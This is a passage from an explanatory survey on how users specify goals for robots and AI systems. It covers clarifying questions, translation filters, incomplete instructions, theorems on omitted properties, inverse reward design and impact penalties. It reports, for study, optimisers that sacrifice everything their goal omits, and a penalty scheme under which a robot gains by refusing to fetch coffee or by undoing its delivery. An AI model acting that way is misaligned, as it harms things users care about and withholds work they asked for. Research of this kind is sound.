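| Height only | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2% |
| Both | 8 × 1 = 8 | 15% |

The robot would ask about the laptop. The number of possible sets of features doubles with each added feature, which is another reason to remove irrelevant features first.

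The method can fail to detect that the user is neglecting a feature if they neglect it in the same way every time. If the laptop happens to lie under the natural path and every demonstration passes straight over it, the cup's distance from the laptop hardly varies. The robot may then conclude that the user was paying attention to the laptop and wanted the cup above it.

In simulation, the robot learned better reward functions when it asked about the detected feature than when it asked about random features. Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people taught a real Franka robot arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table. Each participant received three kinds of request. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first made the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations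 for each request on each of two tasks. In one task the robot had neglected the distance to people, and in the other it had neglected the laptop.

The researchers combined the new demonstrations with a fixed set of earlier ones and measured how much the learned reward function changed, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories. The score rose by 0.021 after the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot. The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but only about 4% of the scale.

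Extra demonstrations could make a reward function worse. Participants were told to focus only on what the robot didn't understand, so they may have taken less care over everything else. A robot that treats such a demonstration as a model of the whole task would learn from the careless parts too. Consistent with this, the other features varied more between participants after the robot named a feature.

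The named request could therefore help both by changing what people demonstrated and by giving the robot a way to weight the demonstrations. Merker and colleagues tested these effects separately. When they removed the weighting, the result for named requests dropped from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as for the other requests. When they gave all three kinds of request the same weighting, the named request was still slightly ahead, but the differences were no longer significant. So most of the measured benefit came from the robot knowing what each demonstration was about. The robot still has to ask to learn this, since it has no grounds to assume that an unguided person was thinking about the laptop.

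Two design choices limit what the study shows about goal checks. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find that feature from a real person's demonstrations. The researchers also told participants about all four objectives and repeated them before each kind of request, so nobody needed the question to remind them that the laptop mattered. That reminder is the help a user with an incomplete goal would need most.

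Even a correct question can be ambiguous. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to it than before. Others thought they should keep the mug as far away as possible. On average, the distance to the named object hardly changed.

Participants who watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had neglected. A video can reveal an obvious fault, such as a four-legged robot dragging its hind legs, but a path that passes slightly too close to someone is harder to diagnose. Even so, five participants preferred to watch the robot first, five preferred to have the feature named, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked watching said it was easier to correct a path they had seen. A robot could show its path and also name the feature it is unsure about.

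### Deciding which translations to trust

Questions take the user's time, so it would help to ask only when the stated goal is likely to be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, developed a filter for language models that translate instructions into temporal logic. It either accepts a formula or withholds it, using the following procedure:

1. It measures how different the instruction is from a set of familiar ones, and withholds a translation if the instruction is too unusual.
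2. It has the language model translate the instruction five times and checks how many of the formulas mean the same thing. If the largest group that agrees has three formulas, the disagreement score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
3. One language model turns the formula back into English, and another rates how well this matches the original instruction. A match of 85% gives a mismatch score of 0.15.
4. It averages the two scores, which gives 0.275 here, and accepts the formula if the average is no higher than a set threshold.

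The third step caught a formula with a time limit in the wrong place. In a similar mistake in the coffee task, the user might want the arm to stay still from 3 to 12 seconds after anyone sits down at the table, but the formula would require it to stay still only if someone sits down between seconds 3 and 12 of the whole task. A person who sat down at second 20 would get no protection. Such a formula is valid and its English version reads smoothly, but the rating model gave the original faulty formula 40 out of 100 for its time constraints.

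To set the threshold, Wang and colleagues use n past translations that they know to be right or wrong. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of wrong formulas it would accept and α is the risk the designer allows. With 200 past translations and an α of 0.10, it can accept at most 19 wrong ones. If new instructions resemble the past ones, then on average no more than 10% of all instructions will lead to a wrong formula that the filter accepts.

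The 10% in that guarantee is a share of all instructions, not of the accepted formulas. In one test, GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic and got nearly half of them wrong. At an α of 0.10, the filter accepted 34.7% of the translations, so up to 0.10/0.347, or about 29%, of the accepted formulas could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. By the same arithmetic, more than half of the withheld ones were wrong. The filter would direct the user first to the translations most likely to be wrong, but the user would still need to check the accepted ones. With a more accurate translator and a different logic, the filter accepted 88.9%, so at most about 11% of those could be wrong.

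Agreement between repeated translations was also an unreliable sign of correctness, since 37.5% of the signal temporal logic formulas on which they agreed were wrong. Some instructions had no single correct translation. In the test collection, 114 instructions appeared with conflicting reference formulas, and only the person who gave such an instruction could say which meaning they intended.

The guarantee also weakens when new instructions differ from the old ones. Wang and colleagues set the threshold on instructions of one level of complexity and tested it on another, in six combinations. Without the first step, the rate of accepted errors ranged from 6.4% to 15.1% and exceeded the 10% limit in four combinations. The first step brought three of those below the limit, but the fourth stayed at 15.1%. They didn't test what happens after the filter withholds a formula, when someone has to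 rewrite the instruction or choose between possible meanings.

### Unseen situations and missing features

A preview shows what the robot would do in one arrangement of the world. The coffee arm may stay away from the laptop in the preview only because the laptop is at the far end of the table today. If a goal causes a bad path in one of every 50 arrangements, five randomly chosen previews would have only about a 10% chance of including a bad path, and the user would need 114 previews for a 90% chance. Software could look for risky arrangements to show, but it would need some measure of what makes a path bad, and the goal may be missing that very information.

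A user's response to one preview can also change the robot's behaviour in situations the user hasn't seen. In the factory study, the penalty for a rule applied to every journey. If a user let the robot cut through an area to save 30 seconds on one journey, it might later do the same on a journey they hadn't previewed.

One advantage of previews over questions is that the user can notice something for which the robot has no feature. For example, they might see the cup pass over an open notebook and object, even though the robot has no measure of distance to notebooks. This works only if the preview shows the notebook, and a simulation that draws only the objects in the robot's model would leave it out. Similarly, a silent animation doesn't show how loudly the cup will land.

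The robot can ask only about features it already has, and Merker and colleagues' filter narrows these to the ones a typical person would care about. This works well unless the user has an unusual concern, such as protecting an apple and a bowl they are painting as a still life. Those objects are easy to add back to the list if the robot can already measure the distance to them. But an arm with no feature for noise would never ask whether it should be quiet, even after watching its user set a cup down gently twenty times beside a sleeping baby.

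## What users leave out of a goal

If a robot can't ask about a property, its user has to think of it without help. The fourth premise assumes that everything that matters to the user is either already in the goal or something they will notice is missing. How likely they are to notice a missing property depends on why they left it out.

### Four kinds of omission

In the coffee task, a user could leave a property out of the goal for any of these reasons:

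- They take it for granted. Someone who asks for coffee doesn't add that it should still be in the cup when it arrives.
- They know about it but aren't thinking about it. The user knows that the laptop is on the table and that coffee would ruin it, but they have a meeting in five minutes and are thinking about that.
- They recognise it only when they see it. The user has never had a robot arm move past their face, so they have no idea how close is too close until it passes 20 centimetres away and they flinch.
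- Nobody could have foreseen it at the time. The glue that holds the handle on a new mug softens in the heat, and not even the manufacturer knows this yet.

These reasons describe the user at a particular moment, so a user can leave out the same property for different reasons at different times. After a near miss with the laptop, the user will probably think about it every time for weeks and then stop.

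A goal check can reach the first three kinds of omission, but the form of the check matters:

| Reason for the omission | Reading the written goal | Answering a specific question | Watching a preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken for granted | rarely helps, because the reader fills the gap without noticing | helps | helps if the plan visibly breaks the expectation |
| Known but not in mind | may help, by giving the user time to think | helps | helps if the preview shows the object |
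| Recognised only on sight | doesn't help | helps little, because the user has to guess | helps if the preview is realistic |
| Unforeseeable | doesn't help | doesn't help | doesn't help |

The entries follow from evidence covered earlier. The tea drinker could answer a question about water but would never think to mention it, and the factory users saw the drawbacks of their traffic rules only when they compared paths.

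Checking a goal before the robot starts cannot catch an omission that nobody could foresee, and the fourth premise is false for such omissions. The only protection against them comes from how the robot treats things its goal doesn't mention or from correcting the goal later.

### What people leave unsaid

In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (VLA stands for vision-language-action model), Xu and Wu (2026) counted what people leave out of ordinary instructions. Fifty college students with no robotics experience each watched 15 videos of a simulated robot moving objects around. For each video, they wrote what they would say to get another person to do the same thing, which produced 750 instructions. Xu and Wu asked them to address a person because people may speak more literally to a robot.

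They divided each task into events, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Each event has an action, an object and a destination, so a task with K events has 3K components. For each component, they recorded whether the instruction left it out, expressed it in a way that the listener had to work out from the scene, or specified it directly. This gave three measures:

- Coverage is the share of the 3K components that the instruction expresses in either way.
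- Groundedness is the share that it specifies directly.
- Decomposition is the number of separate manipulations that the instruction describes, divided by K.

Suppose the user wants a cup, a bowl and a fork in a bin, and says "put the dishes in the bin". This goal has three events and nine components. The instruction expresses all nine, so coverage is 1. It gives the action and the destination directly, but the listener has to look at the table to see which objects are dishes, so groundedness is 6/9, or 0.67. It describes one manipulation instead of three, so decomposition is 0.33.

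The students' instructions became less explicit as the tasks grew:

| Events in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

People used 74% more words for the largest tasks than for a single event, although the largest tasks had at least three times as much to describe. They left out 26% of the components, expressed 47% in a way that depended on the scene, and specified only 27% directly.

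Some of this trend may come from the type of task rather than its size. People described events one by one in 63% of instructions for tasks with no convenient summary, but in only 12% of those for tasks that a simple rule could cover, such as "all the black objects in the bin". The benchmark that Xu and Wu drew on has 56 tasks with several events, and only three of them lack such a summary. Those three each involve just a banana and a Rubik's cube, so every task with three or more events could be shortened easily. People might give more complete instructions for a long list of unrelated chores.

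Rani and colleagues found that people who chose facts from a menu had the opposite tendency, including too many and rarely leaving any out. The two studies differ in several ways, but together they suggest that a menu can prompt people to include facts they would omit if they wrote freely. This only works for facts that someone has put on the menu.

The students had just watched the task, so the study mostly covers properties they took for granted and expected the listener to work out. It also counts only actions, objects and destinations, so "Put the cup on the mat" scores 1 on all three measures even though it doesn't mention the laptop. People may well leave out constraints at least as often as destinations, but the study didn't measure that.

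### What the gaps cost the robots

Xu and Wu then tested three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, with ten runs each, using instructions that had different kinds of gaps. A language model wrote these instructions to match patterns in the students' writing. When 20 other people saw a generated instruction beside a human one, they identified the human one 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

The best of the three policies was π0.5, the model that writes a short subtask before it moves. Its success rates were:

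| What the instruction left the robot to work out | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% |
| Which object or place the words refer to | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 35.2% |
| The action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% |
| The object and destination | "Put it away" | 26.9% |
| What the user physically wants done | "I want to clear the table" | 22.8% |

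The robot's success rate fell a little when an instruction left out a detail the robot could find by looking, and much more when the robot had to infer what the user wanted. It also fell when an instruction combined several events. On tasks with more than one event, π0.5 succeeded in 23.5% of runs when the instruction listed each event and 13.1% when it described them all together. Across the three policies, each event that an instruction merged with another lowered the success rate by 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points. A missing action, object or destination lowered it by 3.6 to 4.8 points, and a missing detail that the robot could find by looking lowered it by 1.0 to 1.6.

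So people are least likely to spell out the separate events in long tasks, where these robots need it most. Software could help by turning "put the dishes in the bin" into an explicit goal that lists the cup, the bowl and the fork. The user could then quickly see if the list missed the fork or included a vase.

π0.5 failed in 62% of runs even when the instruction left nothing out. On tasks with several events, the policies did better when they received the same commands one at a time instead of all at once. For π0-FAST, a related model, success rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Moving the arm back to its starting position between commands also gave the policies no new information about the task, but it added another 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for the third policy, Cosmos3-Edge.

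Xu and Wu call this an execution gap. In the table above, replacing the vaguest instruction with the fullest one raises the success rate by about 15 points, but the robots still fail 62% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that robot arms mostly fail for reasons other than their goals. It also limits how much users can improve results by adding the details they left out, at least with robots like these.

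### Why careful goals stay incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that users would leave things out of a goal even if they took more care, based on decades of research on contracts by economists and legal scholars. Like a robot's goal, a contract tells one party what another wants done. Most contracts are incomplete, even though they often have professional drafters and a lot of money behind them. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

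Several of the reasons they give for gaps in contracts also apply to a robot's goal:

- People can't think of every circumstance that might matter. The coffee user doesn't imagine that someone will put a hearing aid down on the mat.
- Thinking and writing take effort, so people stop when the next line no longer seems worth it. A user who listed every object on the table would have been quicker fetching the coffee.
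- Some conditions are of no use in a contract because nobody can observe or verify them. Likewise, a user can ask for a quiet arm, but a robot without a microphone can't tell whether it is being quiet.
- The parties expect to revise the agreement when they know more. A user may approve a rough goal because they plan to fix it after the first attempt.

Someone who stops writing a goal at four lines because a fifth isn't worth the trouble has made a reasonable choice, and a warning to be careful may not change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a wrongly specified reward "is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their comparison with contracts is limited, because a contract may govern a whole business for years, while a robot's goal may cover half a minute at one table and is much easier to specify almost completely.

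They also point out that a designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is several, including not hurting anyone in the break room. This matters because effort on one task can come at the expense of another. In a well-known example from economics, a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers then spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though test scores are easy to measure.

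The same thing can happen when a user adds a line to a robot's goal. If the coffee is slow to arrive, they might add a bonus for speed. The line correctly describes something they want, but it also makes the arm more likely to cut across the laptop and put the cup down hard. A user who checks each line for accuracy would approve the line.

Human workers can fill gaps in their instructions, but a robot that maximises its reward function follows only the terms that someone wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes with a person hired to do the same job, who is paid for each box under a contract that doesn't mention vases. The person walks around the vase because law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and because they know they could lose money, their job or their reputation if they break it.

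A designer can't write the implied terms into every goal, because they depend on the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will stop them recovering. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think robots will need to learn how a community would judge an action. Language models can now supply some of this knowledge. Merker and colleagues, for example, used one to pick out the features a typical person would care about. This should help with things nearly everyone takes for granted, but less with one person's unusual concerns. When Sikes and Sreedharan had models try to restore missing conditions, the models also added some the user didn't want.

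### What happens to properties the goal leaves out

An omission might seem harmless if the robot has no reason to interfere with the missing property. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe conditions under which it does have a reason. Their model represents the world as a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), with one number for each property the user cares about. Higher numbers are better. The rest of the model is as follows:

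- U(s) is the true value of the state to the user. It rises whenever any property rises.
- C(s) ≤ 0 is the limit on what is possible. C also rises with every property, so improving anything uses up some of a shared resource, such as time or space.
- bᵢ is the lowest value that property i can take.
- Ũ is the stated goal. It depends on only J of the properties, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those.

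All three functions are continuous. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually raises Ũ as high as the limit allows. The user knows nothing else about how it will behave.

Theorem 1 concerns where this process ends. If the state settles at some point s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every property k that the goal does not mention

Every property omitted from the goal ends up at its minimum. If an omitted property were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this frees to raise a property in the goal. The stated goal would then score higher, so the robot would not yet have finished.

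For example, suppose the coffee user cares about speed, steadiness, distance from the laptop and quietness. Each property gets a score of at least 0, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The true value is the sum of the scores. These numbers are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same kind of limit in an example about software that recommends online content. Scoring 5 on every property reaches the limit, since 4 × 5² = 100, and gives the highest possible true value, 20.

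Now suppose the stated goal mentions only speed and steadiness. The robot raises those two and pays for them with the others:

| Speed and steadiness, each | Laptop distance and quietness, each | Stated goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first step in the table raises the stated goal by 2 and leaves the user only about 0.5 worse off. The last step raises it by 0.14 and leaves the user about 1.9 worse off. A robot that stopped early would do little damage in this example, because most of the loss comes from pursuing the last small gains.

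Under Theorem 1, the user can still be better off with the robot than without it. If all four scores started at 3, the true value would be 12, and much of the budget would be unused. The robot could raise speed and steadiness to 6.4 each without changing the other two scores, which would bring the true value to 18.8. It would then start to sacrifice laptop distance and quietness, and the true value would end at 14.1 again, well below the best possible but still above the initial 12. An omission can go unnoticed for some time because the robot's early work is an improvement.

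### How bad it can get

In that example the loss stops at 14.1 because no score can go below 0. Theorem 2 covers cases where an omitted property can fall much further. It states that the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact for every number u if and only if the following holds. For every u, every stated goal of the kind described above, and every omitted property k, there is a number B such that if bₖ < B, optimising the goal eventually brings the true value down to u or lower. Since u can be any number, the user's loss has no limit as long as the omitted property can fall far enough.

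The set contains all states that are possible and worth at least u to the user. "Compact" here means that the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as a world that becomes impossible or undesirable if someone pushes it too far in any direction.

A small example shows why the compactness condition matters. Suppose there are only two properties, x and y, the true value is x + y, and the goal mentions only x. If the limit is x + y ≤ 10, the robot can keep raising x and lowering y by the same amount, and the true value stays at 10. The allowed states worth at least u form an endless strip, which isn't compact, so the theorem doesn't guarantee harm.

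Now suppose the limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and both properties start at 0. Each further rise in x uses more of the budget than the last. x can never rise above about 0.69, however low y goes.

| Lowest possible y | Final x | True value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.5 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.3 |
| −100 | 0.69 | −99.3 |

The robot gives up almost any amount of y for a tiny gain in x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns and two technical conditions are enough to make the set compact. Diminishing returns are common in practice. For example, getting a cup ten seconds sooner is nice, but saving another ten seconds matters less and is harder.

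The theorem applies to every property the goal leaves out, so adding one more property to the goal does not protect those still missing. The same paper shows that the loss disappears if the robot keeps unmentioned properties unchanged, and that regularly updating the goal can help.

### Tasks that end

Theorem 2 describes a robot that pursues its goal without end and can push some omitted property very low. One objection is that household robots don't work this way. The coffee arm puts the cup on the mat and stops. It doesn't keep looking for a slightly faster delivery, because a goal predicate such as "the cup is on the mat" is satisfied once the cup is there, and the arm has nothing more to gain.

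The model also assumes that all the properties compete for the same resource, but many don't. The user may care about the colour of the kitchen walls, but the arm gains nothing by changing it. The goal can permanently leave out a property like this without doing harm.

Both points are fair, and they make the theorems a poor guide to how much damage an ordinary robot will do. But even without endless optimisation, a robot can damage something its goal leaves out if it has one opportunity to gain by doing so. The robot with the boxes has a finite job and still knocks over the vase. Even with a goal predicate, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will accept any side effect that makes the plan shorter.

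A short task limits how many such trades the robot can make, but not how bad each one is. In the table of four scores, the omitted properties fell smoothly, so a small amount of optimisation did little harm. But a laptop stops working once coffee reaches the keyboard, so one bad route can cause most of the possible loss.

Repeating a task also raises the chance of a failure. If the arm brings coffee twice a day and spills on one trip in a thousand, it has about a 52% chance of spilling at least once in a year.

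### How much a complete goal would take

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, look at the same problem from another direction. They estimate how much information a fixed goal would need to contain before a highly capable AI could pursue it safely. They consider goals that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brought them about, which they call consequentialist. Their main result is

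I ≥ D / p

- I is the amount of information about the true objective that the stated goal contains, in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit.
- p measures how likely a capable agent is to succeed if it aims for one particular outcome. It is the figure for the most achievable outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.
- D measures how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome. It compares the lowest average value the designer would accept with roughly what they would get from an agent that optimised an arbitrary goal, and grows as the second figure approaches zero.

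For example, if the designer needs an average value of at least 0.5 and the comparison figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is 1 in 100, the goal has to contain at least 400 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits. Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible. A goal that identifies only one good outcome is useless if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the goal also has to rank many alternatives.

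No user will answer 4 million questions before a robot brings them a cup of coffee. Designers can supply some of the information in advance for all users, for instance by training the robot on human judgements, but that information still counts towards the bound.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent knows its environment perfectly, that it finds the best plan for its goal, and that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under the last assumption, learning that it is bad to spill coffee on a laptop gives no information about spilling it on a tablet, though people and language models easily generalise from one to the other. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value and argue that the requirement could still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. None of these calculations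 is about a robot arm, which has far fewer possible outcomes.

According to the paper, serious harm requires an agent that is good at getting what its goal describes. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they find it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A goal that worked well for a clumsy household robot may therefore not be good enough for a more skilful one.

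They also prove that limiting the agent can make an imperfect goal useful. However few bits of information the designer can provide, there is some goal and some degree of restraint under which the agent does better on average than it would with no information. The theorem doesn't specify how much restraint to choose, but a robot arm that moves slowly and can't reach past the edge of the table has fewer ways to do harm, including harm caused by omissions from the goal that nobody could have foreseen.

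## Caution about what the goal does not mention

If a reward function has no term for a laptop, the robot plans as if the laptop's value were zero, even though nobody chose that value. Researchers have tried replacing this default with uncertainty about the value, a limit on what the robot may change, or a guess about what the user meant.

### The stated goal as evidence

In inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), the robot treats the stated reward function as evidence about the true objective. The designer wrote that function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what the designer wants only in those situations.

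In one example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought of. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive through the lava. But Alice's tests contained no lava, so a reward function that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour in them. Her choice of reward function is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

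The robot needs a model of how designers choose reward functions:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

- w* is the set of weights in the true objective, and w̃ is the set the designer states.
- M̃ is the training situation, meaning the one the designer had in mind.
- φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that a robot pursuing w̃ would produce in M̃.
- β is how good the designer is at choosing reward functions.

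The product w* · φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behaviour. So the better a reward function works in the training situation, the more likely the designer is to state it, regardless of how it works elsewhere.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the probability of w* before the robot sees the stated reward. Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have stated. Without Z(w*), the robot would favour objectives that give every behaviour a high score, whatever the designer wrote.

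A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The training map has a 6-step dirt route and a 4-step shortcut that crosses 3 cells of grass. Each step subtracts 1 point. Alice can state "avoid grass", which leads to the dirt route, or "ignore grass", which leads to the shortcut. She states "avoid grass". The robot initially considers four objectives equally likely, and β is 1.

| True value of a grass cell | True value of a lava cell | Chance that Alice states "avoid grass" | Probability afterwards |
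|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −10 | 98% | 45% |
| −2 | +10 | 98% | 45% |
| 0 | −10 | 12% | 5% |
| 0 | +10 | 12% | 5% |

In the first row, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −10, so the chance is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or 98%. The robot becomes about 90% sure that Alice minds grass, but its belief about lava stays at exactly 50%.

### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If the planner maximises the average reward, +10 and −10 cancel out and lava counts as ordinary ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the planner draw a sample of possible weights and choose the trajectory ξ with the best worst case:

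maximise over ξ: the minimum over w of w · φ(ξ)

Suppose a new map offers a 4-step route across one cell of lava and an 8-step detour with no lava or grass. The lava route scores −4 on average and −14 in the worst case, while the detour scores −8 in both. A planner that uses averages therefore drives through the lava, and the cautious planner, which uses the worst case, takes the detour.

The planner can find one worst case for the whole route or a separate one for each step. In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was much more robust. The researchers suspect this is because the whole-route version needs a single sampled reward function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

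Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for its scores. If the designers score staying put as zero under every reward function, the robot moves only when some route scores above zero under all of them. If they instead score the average behaviour from training as zero, the robot favours routes like those it saw in training. The second choice did best in the comparison, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to test maps that closely resembled the training map, and they expect the right choice to vary.

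### Tests with and without a lava feature

They tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava, compared with a robot that took the stated reward literally, in four conditions:

- **A feature for lava.** The robot can recognise lava, but the training map has none.
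- **Two sensors.** Both identify the terrain correctly in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
- **No lava feature, raw observations.** Each cell gives the robot 50 numbers that depend on the terrain. The designer's reward function comes from fitting a line to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, worth 1, 0.1 and −0.2.
- **No lava feature, with a classifier.** Software first labels each cell as target, dirt or grass, and the reward depends on the label.

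The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had simple terrain features, and the results with raw observations were similar. It can avoid lava without a feature for it because lava produces unfamiliar observations. Reward functions that match on dirt and grass differ widely in how they score those observations, and the lowest score is bad enough to keep the robot away. Both robots did worse with the classifier. It has to give lava one of three familiar labels, and it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target.

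A robot's measurements have to differ when something unfamiliar is present, though the robot doesn't need a feature for everything its user cares about. For example, an arm without a microphone gets the same measurements from a loud landing as from a quiet one.

The method also depends on knowing what the designer had in mind. Suppose a user approves a coffee goal when the table is empty, and a laptop appears the next day. The robot has good reason to doubt that the goal covers laptops. But if the laptop was already there and the user forgot about it, the formula leads the robot to infer, wrongly, that the user probably doesn't care about it, because someone who did would be unlikely to state a goal that sends coffee over it. Inverse reward design therefore protects against new situations much better than it protects against a user's inattention. A preview would improve the evidence, because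 a user who approves the goal after watching the cup pass over the laptop is less likely to have overlooked it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes designers make random, independent errors, while real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. They didn't test the method with people. It also works only if at least one of the reward functions it considers is reasonably close to the true one.

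### The price of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the cautious planner avoids just as it avoids lava.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested cautious planning in simulated 12-by-12 grids. While the robot was unsure of the reward function, its cautious plans earned much less true reward than the best possible plans. Some versions of the robot stayed near the starting point and ignored the goal, a failure that Liampas calls "blindness to success".

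Liampas compared two kinds of caution. One uses the worst reward in a sample of 10 or 100 possible reward functions. The other takes the average reward and subtracts its variance, multiplied by 1 or 100. Multiplying the variance by 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. But Liampas points out that too large a variance penalty could make the robot prefer an action that is certain to do harm. Suppose one action is sure to score −20, and another is equally likely to score 5 or 25. The second has an average of 15 and a variance of 100, so it gets 15 − 100 = −85. That is lower than −20, so the robot chooses the harmful action. A worst-case planner would choose the second action, since its worst score is 5.

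Answers from the user reduce the need for caution. In Liampas's method, the robot proposes several reward functions, and the user picks the one that produces the best behaviour on each of several maps. When each question covered ten maps, with one answer per map, a single question was enough to identify the true reward function. The cautious robot's loss of reward fell sharply once it was nearly certain of that function. When Liampas kept adding features the robot had never seen, it needed about 40 answers. While the cautious robot was still very unsure, the variance of its reward was almost half that of a robot that maximised the average. A program that knew the true reward function gave all the answers, and Liampas expects people to find the questions harder.

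### Leaving everything else unchanged

Instead of working out what the user wants, the robot could leave everything outside its goal as it found it. The earlier result that optimisation drives omitted properties to their minimum depends on the robot being free to change them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens when it isn't. Write the state as (s_J, s_K), where s_J holds the properties in the goal and s_K the rest, and let s_K⁰ be the starting values of the rest. Define the stated goal as

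Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰)

This goal scores the properties it mentions exactly as the user would if everything else stayed the same. Formally, if s_K = s_K⁰, then U(s) = Ũ(s_J) (Proposition 2), which follows by substituting one expression into the other. As long as the robot changes nothing else, every gain on the goal is an equal gain for the user.

In the earlier example with four scores that all start at 3, a robot whose goal covers only speed and steadiness would then stop at a true value of 18.8 instead of ending at 14.1. It can't reach the best possible value, 20, because it has to leave laptop distance and quietness unchanged.

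The goal must still give the right weights to the properties it mentions. Suppose all four scores start at 5, which is the best possible state, and the stated goal counts speed ten times as much as steadiness. The robot raises speed to about 7.0 and lets steadiness fall to 0.7. The true value drops from 20 to 17.7, even though the properties the goal leaves out have not changed.

Holding everything else constant is much harder in a real kitchen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of properties that nobody has identified. Its designers can try to limit change to the world as a whole, but the robot can't deliver coffee without moving a cup, using up coffee and draining its battery. They therefore usually penalise change instead of forbidding it, and have the robot maximise

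R − λ d(s, b)

where b is a baseline state, d measures how far the current state s is from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) finds that all three are difficult to choose in practice.

Leike and colleagues discuss two baselines. One is the world as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. But the user asked for help because they didn't want that outcome. A robot with this baseline can lower its penalty by refusing to fetch the coffee, or by delivering it and then taking it away. The other baseline is an earlier state, such as the one the robot started in. This avoids treating inaction as the ideal, but changes that other people make can count against the robot. If the user picks up their phone from the table, the robot may have a reason to put it back.

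The measure of change matters too. In one of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down and can't retrieve it. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can push it back. Either way the box moves one cell, so a measure based on distance would treat the two moves as equal. The agent's reward is 50 for reaching the goal, minus 1 per step. The hidden performance function subtracts another 5 if the box ends up stuck against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner.

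Later measures count lost options, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them. Relative reachability penalises actions that make other states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation gives the robot a set of extra reward functions and penalises actions that greatly change how well it could pursue them, on the assumption that an action affecting many of these functions probably affects the true objective too. Either measure could discourage the robot from breaking a vase. They are less useful against harm that leaves no lasting change, such as frightening someone by swinging an arm close to their face.

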